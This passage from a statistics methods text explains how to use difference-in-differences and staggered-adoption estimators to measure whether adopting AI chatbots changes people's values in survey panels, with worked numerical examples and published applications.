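Value panels are especially exposed to this problem, because even a slow drift can rival the effects they look for. In the Dutch panel, an age gap of 20 years was enough to make stimulation scores drift apart by almost 0.02 standard deviations a year. The table gives the approximate chance that the usual test would detect a drift of 0.02 a year, assuming yearly waves that all correlate at 0.7:

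| Waves before adoption | 1,000 people per group | 3,800 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 9% | 20% |
| Three | 25% | 64% |
| Four | 49% | 94% |

With two early waves, even the larger panel would miss the drift four times out of five. This is a strong reason to look for panels with three or four early waves, which give a steady drift more time to accumulate. The World Bank blog Development Impact makes the same point about detecting differences in trends in studies generally.

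Extra early waves are much less useful if the threat is a recent event. Roth gives the example of a study of COVID-19 cases, in which parallel trends before 2019 would be of very little use. The Dutch LISS panel's values data from 2008 might help reveal differences in ageing, but they can't show whether people changed jobs just before they took up AI.

**Proceeding only when the test passes** can make the bias worse. Both the early and the later estimates depend on the reference wave, so a chance error in that wave shifts both in the same direction. Suppose that without chance error the early estimate would be −0.02 and the later one, from drift alone, would be +0.02. If the gap in the reference wave happens to be 0.02 too small, the early estimate becomes 0 and the study passes, but the later estimate becomes +0.04, which doubles the bias.

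In Roth's calculations, this selection added up to 103% to the bias in the first period after adoption, and up to 48% to the bias in the average over all later periods. The addition would be small for a panel with two early waves and 3,800 people per group. A drift that biases the first later estimate by 0.020 standard deviations would bias it by about 0.023 in the studies that pass the test. The main problem for such a panel is that the test has little power to detect drift.

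Researchers should therefore report which drifts their test could have detected, and how much bias the others would cause. Roth provides software for this calculation. The confidence interval of an early estimate is more informative than its significance. In the self-enhancement example, the interval for 2022 runs from about −0.04 to +0.02, so the data are compatible with no drift and with a yearly drift of 0.04 points.

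### How much divergence the result can withstand

Instead of asking whether trends are exactly parallel, researchers can ask how far they would have to diverge to overturn the conclusion. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, use the early waves as a yardstick. Let $\delta_t$ be how much further adopters would have moved than the comparison group between the reference wave and wave $t$ without AI. One of their assumptions is that this difference never changes by more than $\bar{M}$ times its largest early change from one wave to the next:

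$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \le \bar{M} \times \max_{s<0}|\delta_{s+1} - \delta_s|$$

In the self-enhancement example, the gap fell by 0.02 between 2021 and 2022 and rose by 0.01 between 2022 and 2023, so the largest early change is 0.02. Leaving sampling error aside, the effect of AI then lies within these bounds:

| Largest allowed change, as a multiple of the early maximum | Effect in 2024 | Effect in 2025 |
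|---|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends) | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.16 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.20 |

If the groups diverge no faster after adoption than they did before, the effect in 2024 is between 0.04 and 0.08. If the divergence could be as much as three times the early maximum, researchers can no longer say that the effect is positive. The 2025 estimate is larger, but its sign becomes uncertain at twice the early maximum because the groups have had two steps in which to diverge.

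Rambachan and Roth regard a multiple of 1 as a natural benchmark when a study has similar numbers of periods before and after adoption. That benchmark can be generous if the early waves cover the pandemic, because the groups may have diverged more than they would in ordinary years. If the early waves were calm and the later ones cover a recession, a multiple of 2 may be more realistic. When waves are unevenly spaced, researchers should also allow for more divergence over longer intervals.

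The bounds depend on how well early change is measured, and a panel with two early waves measures it only once. If that estimate happens to be near zero, the bounds will be misleadingly narrow. Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals account for this sampling error, and in a values panel they could be much wider than the bounds in the table.

These bounds ignore the direction of the early changes. If researchers think the groups differ mainly in a slow process such as ageing, they can assume instead that any drift continues at nearly the same pace. Suppose the gap had widened by 0.02 at each early step. If it kept widening at that rate, the drift would account for 0.02 of the 0.06 in 2024, leaving an effect of 0.04. If the pace could change by up to 0.01 from one step to the next, the effect would be between 0.03 and 0.05.

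A study of English medical practices shows how much such assumptions can matter. In *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, Ellis, Keogh and colleagues (2023) asked whether practices prescribed more antibiotics after they adopted an online consultation system. They compared 176 practices that adopted the system with 6,221 that did not. Adoption seemed to add 1.7 prescriptions per 1,000 patients a month (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.4), an increase of 4.4%.

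Among the 135 practices that adopted later, the estimate for the year before adoption was 0.4, which was not significant (p = 0.251), so the early data looked acceptable. But when the researchers allowed for a steady drift continuing from before adoption, the effect was no longer significant in any year, though they could still rule out large effects.

The estimated effects for the later adopters were 0.9 in the first year and 1.5 in the second. A drift of 0.4 a year would account for 0.4 and 0.8 of these, leaving 0.5 and 0.7. But the drift estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 1.1. At the upper end, drift would account for the whole effect in both years. A test that finds no significant drift therefore doesn't justify treating the drift as zero.

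### When values change before the recorded adoption date

Anticipation is an effect of adoption that begins before the recorded adoption date. It biases the estimate because adopters' scores in the reference wave already include part of the effect. Suppose AI use raises a value by 0.06 points, and 0.02 of this has already appeared in the reference wave. Even with parallel trends, the difference-in-differences estimate is only 0.04, because it subtracts the 0.02 that came early.

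This could happen with AI in several ways:

- **Announced workplace rollouts.** An employer announces in January that everybody will work with an AI assistant from September. Employees who answer a survey in May may already worry about their jobs or look forward to more independence.
- **Publicity after ChatGPT's launch.** People who plan to try a chatbot may reconsider what they want from work before they open an account. Publicity that affects future adopters and everyone else equally cancels out.
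- **Light use before the recorded date.** If researchers count people as adopters only once they use AI monthly, some will have been trying it for months before that.

No published study appears to have measured how soon people's values change when they expect to use AI, so the first two routes are plausible but untested. Researchers can avoid much of the problem that light use causes by taking the baseline from before a person first uses AI.

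Anticipation can also shift values in the opposite direction from the later effect. Suppose announcing a rollout worries employees and makes them care 0.02 points more about security, but the worry disappears once they find the assistant harmless. Their scores return to where they would have been without AI, so the effect after adoption is zero. The difference-in-differences is still −0.02, so AI seems to have made people care less about security.

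**Moving the reference wave back** can correct for anticipation if researchers know roughly when it began. In the self-enhancement example, using 2022 instead of 2023 raises the 2024 estimate from 0.06 to 0.07. If nobody reacted before the 2022 wave, the new estimate includes the whole effect.

The drawback is that trends now have to be parallel for two years instead of one. The only remaining early change is the 0.02 between 2021 and 2022. If the groups could diverge by that much in each of the two years, the effect would lie between 0.03 and 0.11, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 before. A panel with only two early waves would have no early change left for estimating how far the groups might diverge.

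To choose the reference wave well, researchers need other dates besides the adoption date. They can ask employees when they first heard about the rollout and everyone else when they decided to start using AI.

### Telling anticipation from a difference in trends

Suppose the gap between adopters and the comparison group widens by 0.03 points between the last two waves before adoption. Future adopters may already be reacting to AI, or their values may be changing for another reason that also leads them to adopt it. Either process would produce exactly the same plot. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, expresses the problem in one equation:

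$$\Delta_t = \delta_t + (\varphi_t - \varphi_{t-1})$$

$\Delta_t$ is the observed change in the gap since the previous wave, $\delta_t$ is the part of that change that would have occurred without AI, and $\varphi_t$ is the anticipation effect at wave $t$. Researchers can measure $\Delta_t$ from the panel, but not $\delta_t$ or $\varphi_t$ separately.

The two explanations require opposite corrections. Suppose the first estimate after adoption is 0.06. If the earlier widening was anticipation and trends were otherwise parallel, the reference wave already contained 0.03 of the effect, and the full effect is 0.09. If the widening was a drift that continued at the same pace, it accounts for half of the estimate, and the effect is 0.03. Automatically subtracting the early widening could therefore make the error worse.

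Fenaroli's method considers both explanations at once. Researchers choose a range for the anticipation effect and treat the rest of the early widening as a difference in trends. They then let that difference recur after adoption, up to a multiple $M$ of its early size. With one early change, no anticipation at the first wave and an anticipation effect of $a$ in the reference wave, the bounds are:

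$$\text{Effect} = \text{estimate} + a \pm M\,|\Delta - a|$$

For an early widening of 0.03, a later estimate of 0.06 and $M = 1$, they are as follows:

| Anticipation in the reference wave | Early difference in trends | Effect of AI | Multiple at which the sign is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.09 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 to 0.09 | 8 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.09 | None |

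Anticipation strengthens the conclusion here if it is in the same direction as the effect, because a difference in trends then accounts for less of the early widening, and weakens it if it is in the opposite direction. If researchers assume only that anticipation was between 0 and 0.03, the effect could still be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.09, the same range as with no anticipation. To narrow the range, they need evidence that at least some anticipation occurred.

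An announcement date can provide such evidence. Before an employer announces a rollout, employees have nothing to anticipate, so any early divergence must be a difference in trends. Suppose the gap widened by 0.01 between two waves before the announcement and by 0.03 between the announcement and the rollout. If differences in trends were no larger than before, they account for between −0.01 and 0.01 of the 0.03, and anticipation accounts for 0.02 to 0.04. With a later estimate of 0.06 and $M = 1$, the effect of AI, including anticipation, is between 0.07 and 0.11. This calculation requires three early waves, two of them before the announcement.

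Fenaroli applied this approach to Medicare Part D, which added prescription drugs to public health insurance for older Americans. The law passed in December 2003 but took effect only in January 2006, so people could postpone buying drugs until they had coverage. She compared people aged 65 to 70 with people aged 60 to 64 to see whether the programme had raised drug spending.

Assuming no one postponed spending in anticipation of the programme, the conclusion that spending rose would hold as long as the later difference in trends stayed below about 1.97 times the largest early one. Allowing for the amount of postponement that the data suggested reduced this multiple to between 1 and 1.6. Postponement had lowered spending just before the programme began, which made the later rise look larger than it was.

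Most people who start using a chatbot at home have no announcement date. For them, researchers can instead assume that some share $k$ of the effect had appeared by the reference wave. If trends are parallel, the full effect is the estimate divided by $1-k$, so an estimate of 0.06 becomes 0.08 if $k$ is a quarter. As long as $k$ is below 1, this correction can't change the sign of the effect, but it can make a large effect much harder to rule out.

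Allowing for anticipation weakened Fenaroli's conclusion about a school funding reform in New York City. The reform followed years of litigation, so private schools could have reacted long before it began. She tested whether the data ruled out a loss of more than 0.1 private schools near each public school. Assuming no anticipation, the data ruled this out until the difference in trends after the reform reached 1.3 times the largest difference before it. When she allowed up to 30% of the effect to come before the reform, that threshold fell to about 0.52 times.

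In a study of AI, light use may account for most of the early change, and a panel that records both first use and regular use can check this. Some adopters will have gone from never using AI to using it every month between two consecutive waves, so light use can't have affected their scores in the reference wave. If the estimated effect is much larger for them than for people who started gradually, light use may have hidden part of the effect in the gradual group, although the difference could also arise because people who take up AI so quickly respond to it more strongly.

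## When people adopt at different times

In the examples so far, all adopters started using AI between the same two waves. In a real panel, some start in 2023, others in 2024 and others later, a pattern statisticians call staggered adoption. People who first adopt in the same period form an adoption cohort. Staggered adoption is common in other fields too. Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, counted 93 difference-in-differences papers published in five economics journals in 2014 and 2015, and half of them involved staggered adoption. Nearly all such work relied on a two-way fixed effects regression, which can get the size and even the sign of an effect wrong.

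### How the usual regression goes wrong

The regression has a constant for each person, a constant for each wave and one coefficient for adoption:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $D_{it}$ is 1 once person $i$ has adopted and 0 before that. Researchers usually read $\beta$ as the average effect of adoption.

Suppose a panel has three waves and two cohorts of equal size. Without AI, everybody's score would fall by 0.02 points at each wave. Cohort A adopts just before wave 2, and AI raises its average score by 0.10 at that wave and by 0.40 at wave 3. Cohort B adopts just before wave 3, and AI raises its average score by 0.10 at that wave. These effects are far larger than researchers should expect in a values panel, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

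| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort A, average score | 3.50 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Effect of AI on cohort A | None | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Cohort B, average score | 3.30 | 3.28 | 3.36 |
| Effect of AI on cohort B | None | None | 0.10 |

The average of the three effects is 0.20, but the regression gives −0.05. It reaches this figure by averaging two comparisons:

- **Waves 1 to 2.** Cohort A adopts and rises by 0.08, while cohort B has not adopted and falls by 0.02. The difference is 0.10, which is the correct effect on cohort A at wave 2.
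- **Waves 2 to 3.** Cohort B adopts and rises by 0.08. Cohort A's adoption status doesn't change, so the regression uses it as the comparison group. But cohort A rises by 0.28, because the effect of AI on it is still growing. The difference is −0.20.

The regression weights the two comparisons equally, so its estimate is the average of 0.10 and −0.20, which is −0.05. The estimate is negative even though AI raised both cohorts' scores at every wave after they adopted it.

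Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call the second kind of comparison "forbidden". They show that in a panel like this one, whatever the effects are, the regression gives

$$\beta = \tau_{A2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_{B3} - \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_{A3}$$

where $\tau_{A2}$ is the effect on cohort A at wave 2, and so on. The effect on cohort A at wave 3 has a negative weight, so the more AI changes people in the long run, the lower the estimate.

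If the effect fades, the regression overstates the average effect instead. Suppose the effect is 0.40 at the first wave after adoption in both cohorts, and cohort A's has shrunk to 0.10 by wave 3. The true average is 0.30, but the regression gives 0.55. Borusyak and colleagues found this error when they reanalysed data on how American households spent tax rebates that arrived at different dates. Most of the extra spending came in the first month, and a common version of the regression, which grouped the later weeks together, substantially overstated the total. The effect of AI on values might grow or fade, so a values panel could face either error. If the effect stayed the same after adoption, the regression would give the correct average in this example.

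Goodman-Bacon proved the general result, now called the Goodman-Bacon decomposition. In a panel where everybody answers every wave, the regression estimate is a weighted average of all the simple two-group comparisons in the data. With three cohorts and a group of never-adopters, there are nine such comparisons. The weights depend on each group's size and adoption date, and cohorts that adopt near the middle of the panel get the most weight. Adding a wave can therefore change the estimate even if the effects of adoption stay the same.

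He applied the decomposition to a study of American states that let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. The regression put the laws' effect at about 3 fewer suicides per million women, while the average effect over the years after the reforms was closer to 5 fewer. More than a third of the regression's weight was on comparisons between states that changed their laws at different dates, and the effects changed over time.

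Including people who never adopt reduces the problem but doesn't always solve it. In the example, adding an equally large group of them raises the estimate from −0.05 to 0.10, which is half the true average. The 0.40 effect then has zero weight in the estimate.

Borusyak and colleagues give a rule for when negative weights disappear in a complete panel. There must be at least as many interviews with never-adopters before anybody adopts as there are with not-yet-adopters from the first adoption onwards. Suppose 20 people in every 100 never adopt AI, and another 20 start just before each of the last four waves. With four waves before the first adoption, the two counts are 80 and 120 interviews, so some effects get negative weights. The panel would need six waves before the first adoption, which few value panels have.

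### Why an event-study regression does not solve it

Researchers can give the regression a separate coefficient for each length of use, so that the effect can grow or fade. But this version assumes that every cohort has the same effect after the same length of use. In the example, it estimates the effect at the second wave of use from the gap between the cohorts at wave 3 plus the effect at the first wave of use:

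$$(0.40 - 0.10) + 0.10 = 0.40$$

This is correct only because both cohorts started with an effect of 0.10. If cohort B had started with a more capable system and an effect of 0.25, the regression would give (0.40 − 0.25) + 0.10 = 0.25 for cohort A at wave 3, instead of the true 0.40. The panel has no valid comparison for cohort A at wave 3 because everyone has adopted by then.

The estimates for the waves before adoption can mislead as well. The economists Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham showed that these estimates can reflect how the effects after adoption differ between cohorts, so researchers might see a pre-trend where none exists or miss a real one.

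Without never-adopters, a regression with a term for every wave before and after adoption can't determine the slope of the plot. Suppose every cohort's scores rise by 0.02 at each wave. AI may have no effect while everyone drifts upwards, or scores would have stayed level without AI and each person's score rises by 0.02 per wave as they approach adoption and after it. Both explanations fit the data equally well. Statistical software may resolve this by dropping an arbitrary term, which can tilt the whole plot and create a false pre-trend.

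Borusyak and colleagues avoid these problems by testing for early differences using only scores from before adoption. Under simple assumptions about chance error, passing their test doesn't add to the bias, whereas Roth found that passing the usual test can.

### Estimators that avoid the faulty comparisons

Economists have developed several methods that never use people who have already adopted as a comparison group. Four of them are in common use.

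**Callaway and Sant'Anna** estimate a separate effect for each cohort at each wave, then average these effects. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call them group-time average treatment effects. For the cohort that adopts at wave $g$, the effect at wave $t$ is

$$(\bar{Y}_{g,t} - \bar{Y}_{g,g-1}) - (\bar{Y}_{C,t} - \bar{Y}_{C,g-1})$$

The reference wave $g-1$ is the last one before adoption. The comparison group $C$ is either the never-adopters or everyone who has not adopted by wave $t$. Researchers have to assume no anticipation, and parallel trends between the cohort and this group. They can limit the parallel-trends assumption to people with similar characteristics and adjust for those characteristics, for example with a doubly robust estimator.

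At wave 2, cohort B can serve as the comparison group for cohort A because B has not adopted yet. The estimate is (3.58 − 3.50) − (3.28 − 3.30) = 0.10, which is correct. At wave 3 everyone has adopted, so the method gives no estimate for either cohort. Researchers can still conclude from the two cohorts' changes since wave 1, 0.36 and 0.06, that the effect on A at wave 3 is 0.30 larger than the effect on B. But the effects themselves could be 0.40 and 0.10, 0.30 and zero, or 0.10 and −0.20.

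If the panel also includes never-adopters who score 3.10, 3.08 and 3.06 at waves 1, 2 and 3, researchers can recover all three effects. For cohort A at wave 3, the estimate is (3.86 − 3.50) − (3.06 − 3.10) = 0.40. For cohort B, it is (3.36 − 3.28) − (3.06 − 3.08) = 0.10.

The same limit applies to longer panels. If a cohort adopts before each yearly wave from 2023 to 2026 and nobody abstains, researchers can estimate the effect on the 2023 cohort only through the 2025 wave, because everyone has adopted by the 2026 wave. Later waves can show differences between cohorts but not the effect of adoption on any of them.

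Researchers also have to decide how to average. In the example with never-adopters, the average over all scores after adoption is 0.20, but this counts cohort A twice because it has two waves after adoption. In their software guide, *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*, Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend averaging within each cohort first, then across cohorts in proportion to their size. That gives 0.25 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.175 overall. Both averages are legitimate, so researchers should state which one they report.

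**Sun and Abraham** use a regression in which every cohort has its own coefficient for each length of use, then average the coefficients, weighted by cohort size. The comparison group is never-adopters. If there are none, researchers use the last cohort to adopt and drop the waves after it adopts. The assumptions are again parallel trends and no anticipation. Without extra controls, the results match those of Callaway and Sant'Anna's method with the same comparison group.

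**Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess** fill in, or impute, the score that each adopter would have had without AI. This takes three steps:

1. Estimate the constants for people and waves using only never-adopters' scores and the scores of adopters before they adopt.
2. Add the two constants to predict each adopter's score without AI at every later wave, and subtract the prediction from the actual score.
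3. Average these differences over whichever people and waves the study is about.

The comparison group therefore includes both never-adopters and not-yet-adopters, and the baseline uses all the earlier waves instead of just the last one. This makes the estimates more precise. In the tax-rebate data, confidence intervals were about 50% longer with de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's method than with this one, and two to three and a half times as long with Sun and Abraham's. A 50% longer interval is equivalent to losing more than half the sample. As with any averaging of waves, the gain for a values panel depends on people having settled dispositions.

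The drawback of imputation is that it requires parallel trends in every wave, including those long before adoption. Suppose the gap between adopters and never-adopters was 0.34 in 2020 and 0.40 in 2021 and 2022, and would have stayed at 0.40 without AI. The average gap before adoption is 0.38, so imputation produces a false effect of 0.02. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method uses the last gap before adoption as its baseline, so it produces no false effect.

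De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille compare people whose use changes with people who started from the same level of use and have not changed yet. When adoption is permanent and nobody uses AI at the first wave, this method is the same as Callaway and Sant'Anna's with not-yet-adopters and never-adopters as the comparison group, and it needs the same assumptions. But it also works when people stop using AI or use it in different amounts.

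Researchers have applied some of these methods to the adoption of AI. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined open-source software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different dates. It used the ordinary regression, imputation, and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, and found a short-term rise in development speed and a long-term rise in code complexity. These outcomes are unrelated to values, but the ordinary regression is poorly suited to effects that, like these, differ between the short and the long term.

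None of these methods makes parallel trends more likely to hold. Callaway and Sant'Anna found that increases in the minimum wage reduced teenage employment, where a two-way fixed effects regression showed no loss. But they also tested for parallel trends and found evidence against them, so they advise caution about the result. Arkhangelsky and Imbens recommend against using two-way fixed effects regression routinely, but think the concern about negative weights has perhaps been exaggerated. In their view, the newer estimators let effects vary freely but keep unrealistically strong assumptions about what would have happened without treatment. For a values panel with effects of 0.05, a difference in trends may well be a larger danger than negative weights.

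### Never-adopters or not-yet-adopters

People who start using AI in 2026 probably resemble those who started in 2024 more than people who never adopt it do. That makes people who have not yet adopted AI an attractive comparison group, but the group shrinks as its members adopt, so estimates become less precise just as slow effects have had time to build up. Suppose 1,000 panel members adopt in 2023, and 3,000 others have still not adopted by the 2024 wave, but only 500 of those remain non-adopters by the 2026 wave. If people's scores correlate at 0.7 between waves, the smallest effect that researchers can reliably detect in the 2023 cohort rises from 0.08 standard deviations in 2024 to 0.12 in 2026.

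The comparison group also changes from wave to wave. The 3,000 people in it in 2024 include many who adopt soon after, while the 500 left in 2026 are the most reluctant. If reluctant people's values change more slowly, the estimated effect will shift as the others leave the group. Researchers can check for this by comparing adopters at every earlier wave only with the people who adopt last.

Never-adopters can still serve as a comparison group, but they are becoming fewer and less typical of the population, and researchers can't identify them with certainty until the panel ends. Not-yet-adopters are also imperfect, because those about to adopt may already have changed in anticipation.

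*How Divorce Reforms Induced Married Couples to Supply More Labor* (Baigabulov, 2026) studies American laws that let courts divide a couple's property after divorce. Every state in the comparison eventually passed such a law, so there were no never-adopters, and Baigabulov used states that had not yet passed one as the comparison group. Imputation and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gave similar results, and he made imputation his main method because it was more precise.

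Both methods showed that wives worked more after the reform, while an earlier study using an ordinary regression had found no significant effect. The change of method may explain the difference, but Baigabulov also analysed a narrower set of states, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the method.

When a panel has enough people in both comparison groups, researchers should estimate the effect using each group separately. Similar estimates are reassuring, though both could be biased in the same way. If the estimates differ, at least one of the two parallel-trends assumptions is probably wrong, and the waves before adoption may show which.

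### When people stop, restart or use AI in different amounts

The methods of Callaway and Sant'Anna, Sun and Abraham, and Borusyak and colleagues treat adoption as permanent, so they measure the effect of starting to use AI. Callaway and Sant'Anna compare this assumption to the practice in job training studies, where researchers often count everyone who ever took part as treated.

An ordinary regression with an indicator of current use misestimates an effect that outlasts the use that caused it. Suppose a group uses AI only at wave 2, and its score rises by 0.10 and stays there. The regression compares wave 2 with the average of waves 1 and 3, when the group was not using AI. Wave 3 still includes the 0.10, so the estimated effect is only 0.05.

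The method in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) allows for such lasting effects. It keeps wave 1 as the baseline and gives an estimated effect of 0.10 at both later waves. The wave 3 estimate is the effect of using AI for one wave and then stopping. In a real panel, it would be an average over people who continued, stopped or restarted.

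Researchers can report continuing and former users separately, but the difference between them is not the effect of stopping. If continuing users' scores have risen by 0.12 and former users' by 0.04, stopping may have reversed part of the change. It is equally possible that people whom AI affected less were more likely to lose interest in it.

A panel that began in 2025 will include many people who already used AI at the first wave. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's method would compare someone who goes from two hours a week to ten with someone who stays at two. This works only if their values would have changed equally had both stayed at two hours. But one may have started using AI a month before the first wave and the other two years before, and their values may still be adjusting at different rates. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* discusses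 a possible solution, assuming that each further period of use has the same effect in every group that was already using AI at the start, but describes this as a strong restriction. An adoption history would help researchers compare people who have used AI for about the same length of time.

**Amounts of use.** Borusyak and colleagues note that researchers can also estimate an effect per unit of treatment, provided that everybody starts from zero. Suppose half of the adopters use AI for two hours a week and change by 0.02 points, and the other half use it for ten hours and change by 0.20. The effect per weekly hour is 0.010 for light users and 0.020 for heavy users, or 0.015 on average. Dividing a group's average effect by its average hours is safer than dividing person by person, because someone who uses AI for six minutes a week and whose score happens to rise by 0.5 would count as changing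 by 5 points per weekly hour.

Heavy users changed by 0.18 points more than light users, but eight more hours a week might not change a light user by the same amount, because people who find conversations with a chatbot absorbing may both use it more and change more with every hour. To read the 0.18 as the effect of the extra hours, researchers would have to assume that heavy users would have changed as much as light users did if they had used AI as little. This assumption goes beyond ordinary parallel trends, which concerns only what would have happened without AI.

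### AI systems change between cohorts

Someone who adopts AI in early 2023 starts with a different system from someone who adopts it in 2026. By 2026 both may use the same chatbot, but the earlier adopter has already used AI for three years, partly through systems that no longer exist. A study that reports a single "effect of AI" averages over these different experiences.

In *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, Athey and Imbens (2018) treat the adoption date itself as the treatment, so a person has one potential score in 2026 if she adopts in 2023, another if she adopts in 2025, and another if she never adopts. Researchers can reduce these to two scores, with and without AI, only if people's values don't change in anticipation of adopting and the length of use makes no difference. Athey and Imbens call the second condition invariance to history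 and consider it very strong in general. For AI, it would mean that a person's values are the same whether she has used it for three years or one week, so a values panel should not assume it.

If effects differ between cohorts and waves, researchers will want to know why. People may change more the longer they use AI, systems may become more influential from year to year, or later adopters may respond more strongly. The difficulty is that length of use is simply the current date minus the adoption date, so these explanations overlap. Suppose researchers find the following effects, in scale points:

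| Adoption cohort | 2023 wave | 2024 wave | 2025 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2024 | | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2025 | | | 0.06 |

One explanation is that AI systems became more influential by 0.02 a year and length of use made no difference. Another is that every year of use adds 0.02, the systems' influence stayed the same, and each new cohort responds 0.02 more strongly from the start. Both produce exactly this table, and researchers could not tell them apart by using a larger panel. But if AI systems stopped changing, the effects would stay at 0.06 under the first explanation and keep growing under the second.

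Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady ones. If the effects on all cohorts grew slowly and then jumped by 0.05 between two waves, length of use would probably not be the cause, because the cohorts had been using AI for different lengths of time. A new kind of system might be responsible, but so might any other event that affected adopters more than non-adopters. Researchers can learn more by recording which systems people use and what they use them for. If some adopters stayed with an older system while others moved to a newer one, researchers can compare the two groups, although the groups may differ in other ways because people chose their own systems.

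**Changes in who is included** can also look like changes in the effect. Suppose AI shifts people who adopted in 2023 by a constant 0.03 points and people who adopted in 2025 by a constant 0.09, and the panel's last wave is in 2026. If the cohorts are the same size, the average effect is 0.06 in the year of adoption and one year later. After two and three years it is 0.03, because only the 2023 cohort has used AI for that long. The effect seems to fade in a plot of these averages, although it doesn't fade for anybody. To avoid this, researchers can plot each cohort separately, or average only over people the panel observes at every length of use being compared.

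Separate estimates for each cohort do not predict the effects of a system released next year. Arkhangelsky and Imbens note that leaving effects completely unrestricted conflicts with the usual aim of predicting them for other people and periods. A forecast requires an assumption, such as that the difference between successive cohorts will continue. Researchers should state that assumption explicitly and keep it separate from the estimates.

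### Choosing an estimator and reporting the results

| Panel | Main estimator | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody adopts between the same two waves | Ordinary difference-in-differences or event study | Never-adopters |
| Different adoption dates, one to three earlier waves | Callaway and Sant'Anna | Not-yet-adopters and never-adopters together, then never-adopters alone |
| Different adoption dates, four or more earlier waves with parallel trends | Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | Not-yet-adopters and never-adopters |
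| Few never-adopters, or very unusual ones | Callaway and Sant'Anna, up to the last wave before the final cohort adopts | Not-yet-adopters |
| People stop, restart or change how much they use AI | De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | People with the same initial use who have not changed it |
| Everybody already uses AI at the first wave | None for the effect of starting | None |

The Dutch LISS panel fits the second row because many adopters may have only two or three usable baselines. GESIS Panel.pop, with its yearly values module, could fit the third row if its data show when people adopted AI. Sun and Abraham's method is a reasonable alternative in the second row for researchers who prefer a regression and have enough never-adopters.

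Whichever estimator they choose, researchers should report:

- **The number of people in each cohort and in the comparison group at every wave.** Readers can then see where the comparison group becomes too small to support an estimate.
- **The effect for each cohort at each wave, with confidence intervals.** Most single cohorts will be too small to show a realistic effect reliably, so the main result will have to be an average across cohorts.
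- **The average they chose in advance, and its weights.** A change from 0.20 to 0.175, as in the example, can come from the weights alone.
- **The results with a second estimator and, where possible, a second comparison group.** If imputation and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method disagree by more than chance would explain, trends may not have been parallel in the earlier waves.
- **The ordinary regression, if they include it, together with its Goodman-Bacon weights.** These show how much of the estimate comes from comparisons with people who had already adopted.

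## Using adoption that people did not choose for themselves

When people choose to use AI, whatever led them to it may also have changed their values. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying cases where someone else made the decision, such as an employer buying licences for a whole office or a school giving every pupil an account. They then compare people who were given access with people who were not.

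The studies below measured work and wellbeing rather than basic values, so their results are not evidence about value change, but a values panel could borrow their designs.

### Danish employers that encourage chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked whether chatbots had changed Danish workers' earnings and hours. They surveyed people in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including software development, teaching and accountancy. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces answered their main survey in late 2024.

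By then ChatGPT had been available for two years, but the researchers did not need to collect a baseline because they had chosen their respondents from government registers. They could link each person's answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation going back to 2008. A panel that already has old value scores could do much the same by adding questions about each member's history of AI use.

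To compare workers, they used an event-study regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t X_i + \beta_t A_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the log of a worker's earnings in month $t$, and $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each worker. $X_i$ stands for the worker's occupation, age, sex and experience. Its coefficient $\lambda_t$ can differ every month, which allows young people's earnings, for example, to grow faster than older people's. $A_i$ marks people who have used a chatbot for work. The result of interest, $\beta_t$, is how much more adopters' earnings have changed since November 2022 than those of the comparison group, non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots.

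Adopters whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than the comparison group, and those whose employers did not earned 4% more. These gaps existed before ChatGPT launched. Adopters' earnings had been growing slightly faster before the launch, and that trend did not break afterwards. The monthly estimates ruled out effects larger than 3%. A second regression, which averaged the effect over each year and allowed adopters' earnings to follow their own steady trend, ruled out effects larger than 2%. That 2% limit is about 0.07 standard deviations of the change in earnings among similar workers, which is close to the precision a values panel needs.

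A separate trend is hard to estimate from only two or three early waves, however; Humlum and Vestergaard had 22 months of records before the launch. The trend can also absorb part of an effect that builds up slowly. By December 2024, adopters' hours in their latest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to the comparison group, a sign that more of them had changed occupation. When the regression included the trend, the estimated difference was only 1.3%. Estimates of a slow effect of AI on values could shrink in the same way.

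Chatbots may help people change occupations, or people who have just changed occupations may find chatbots especially useful. The second possibility would support the earlier concern that a new job could affect both AI use and values.

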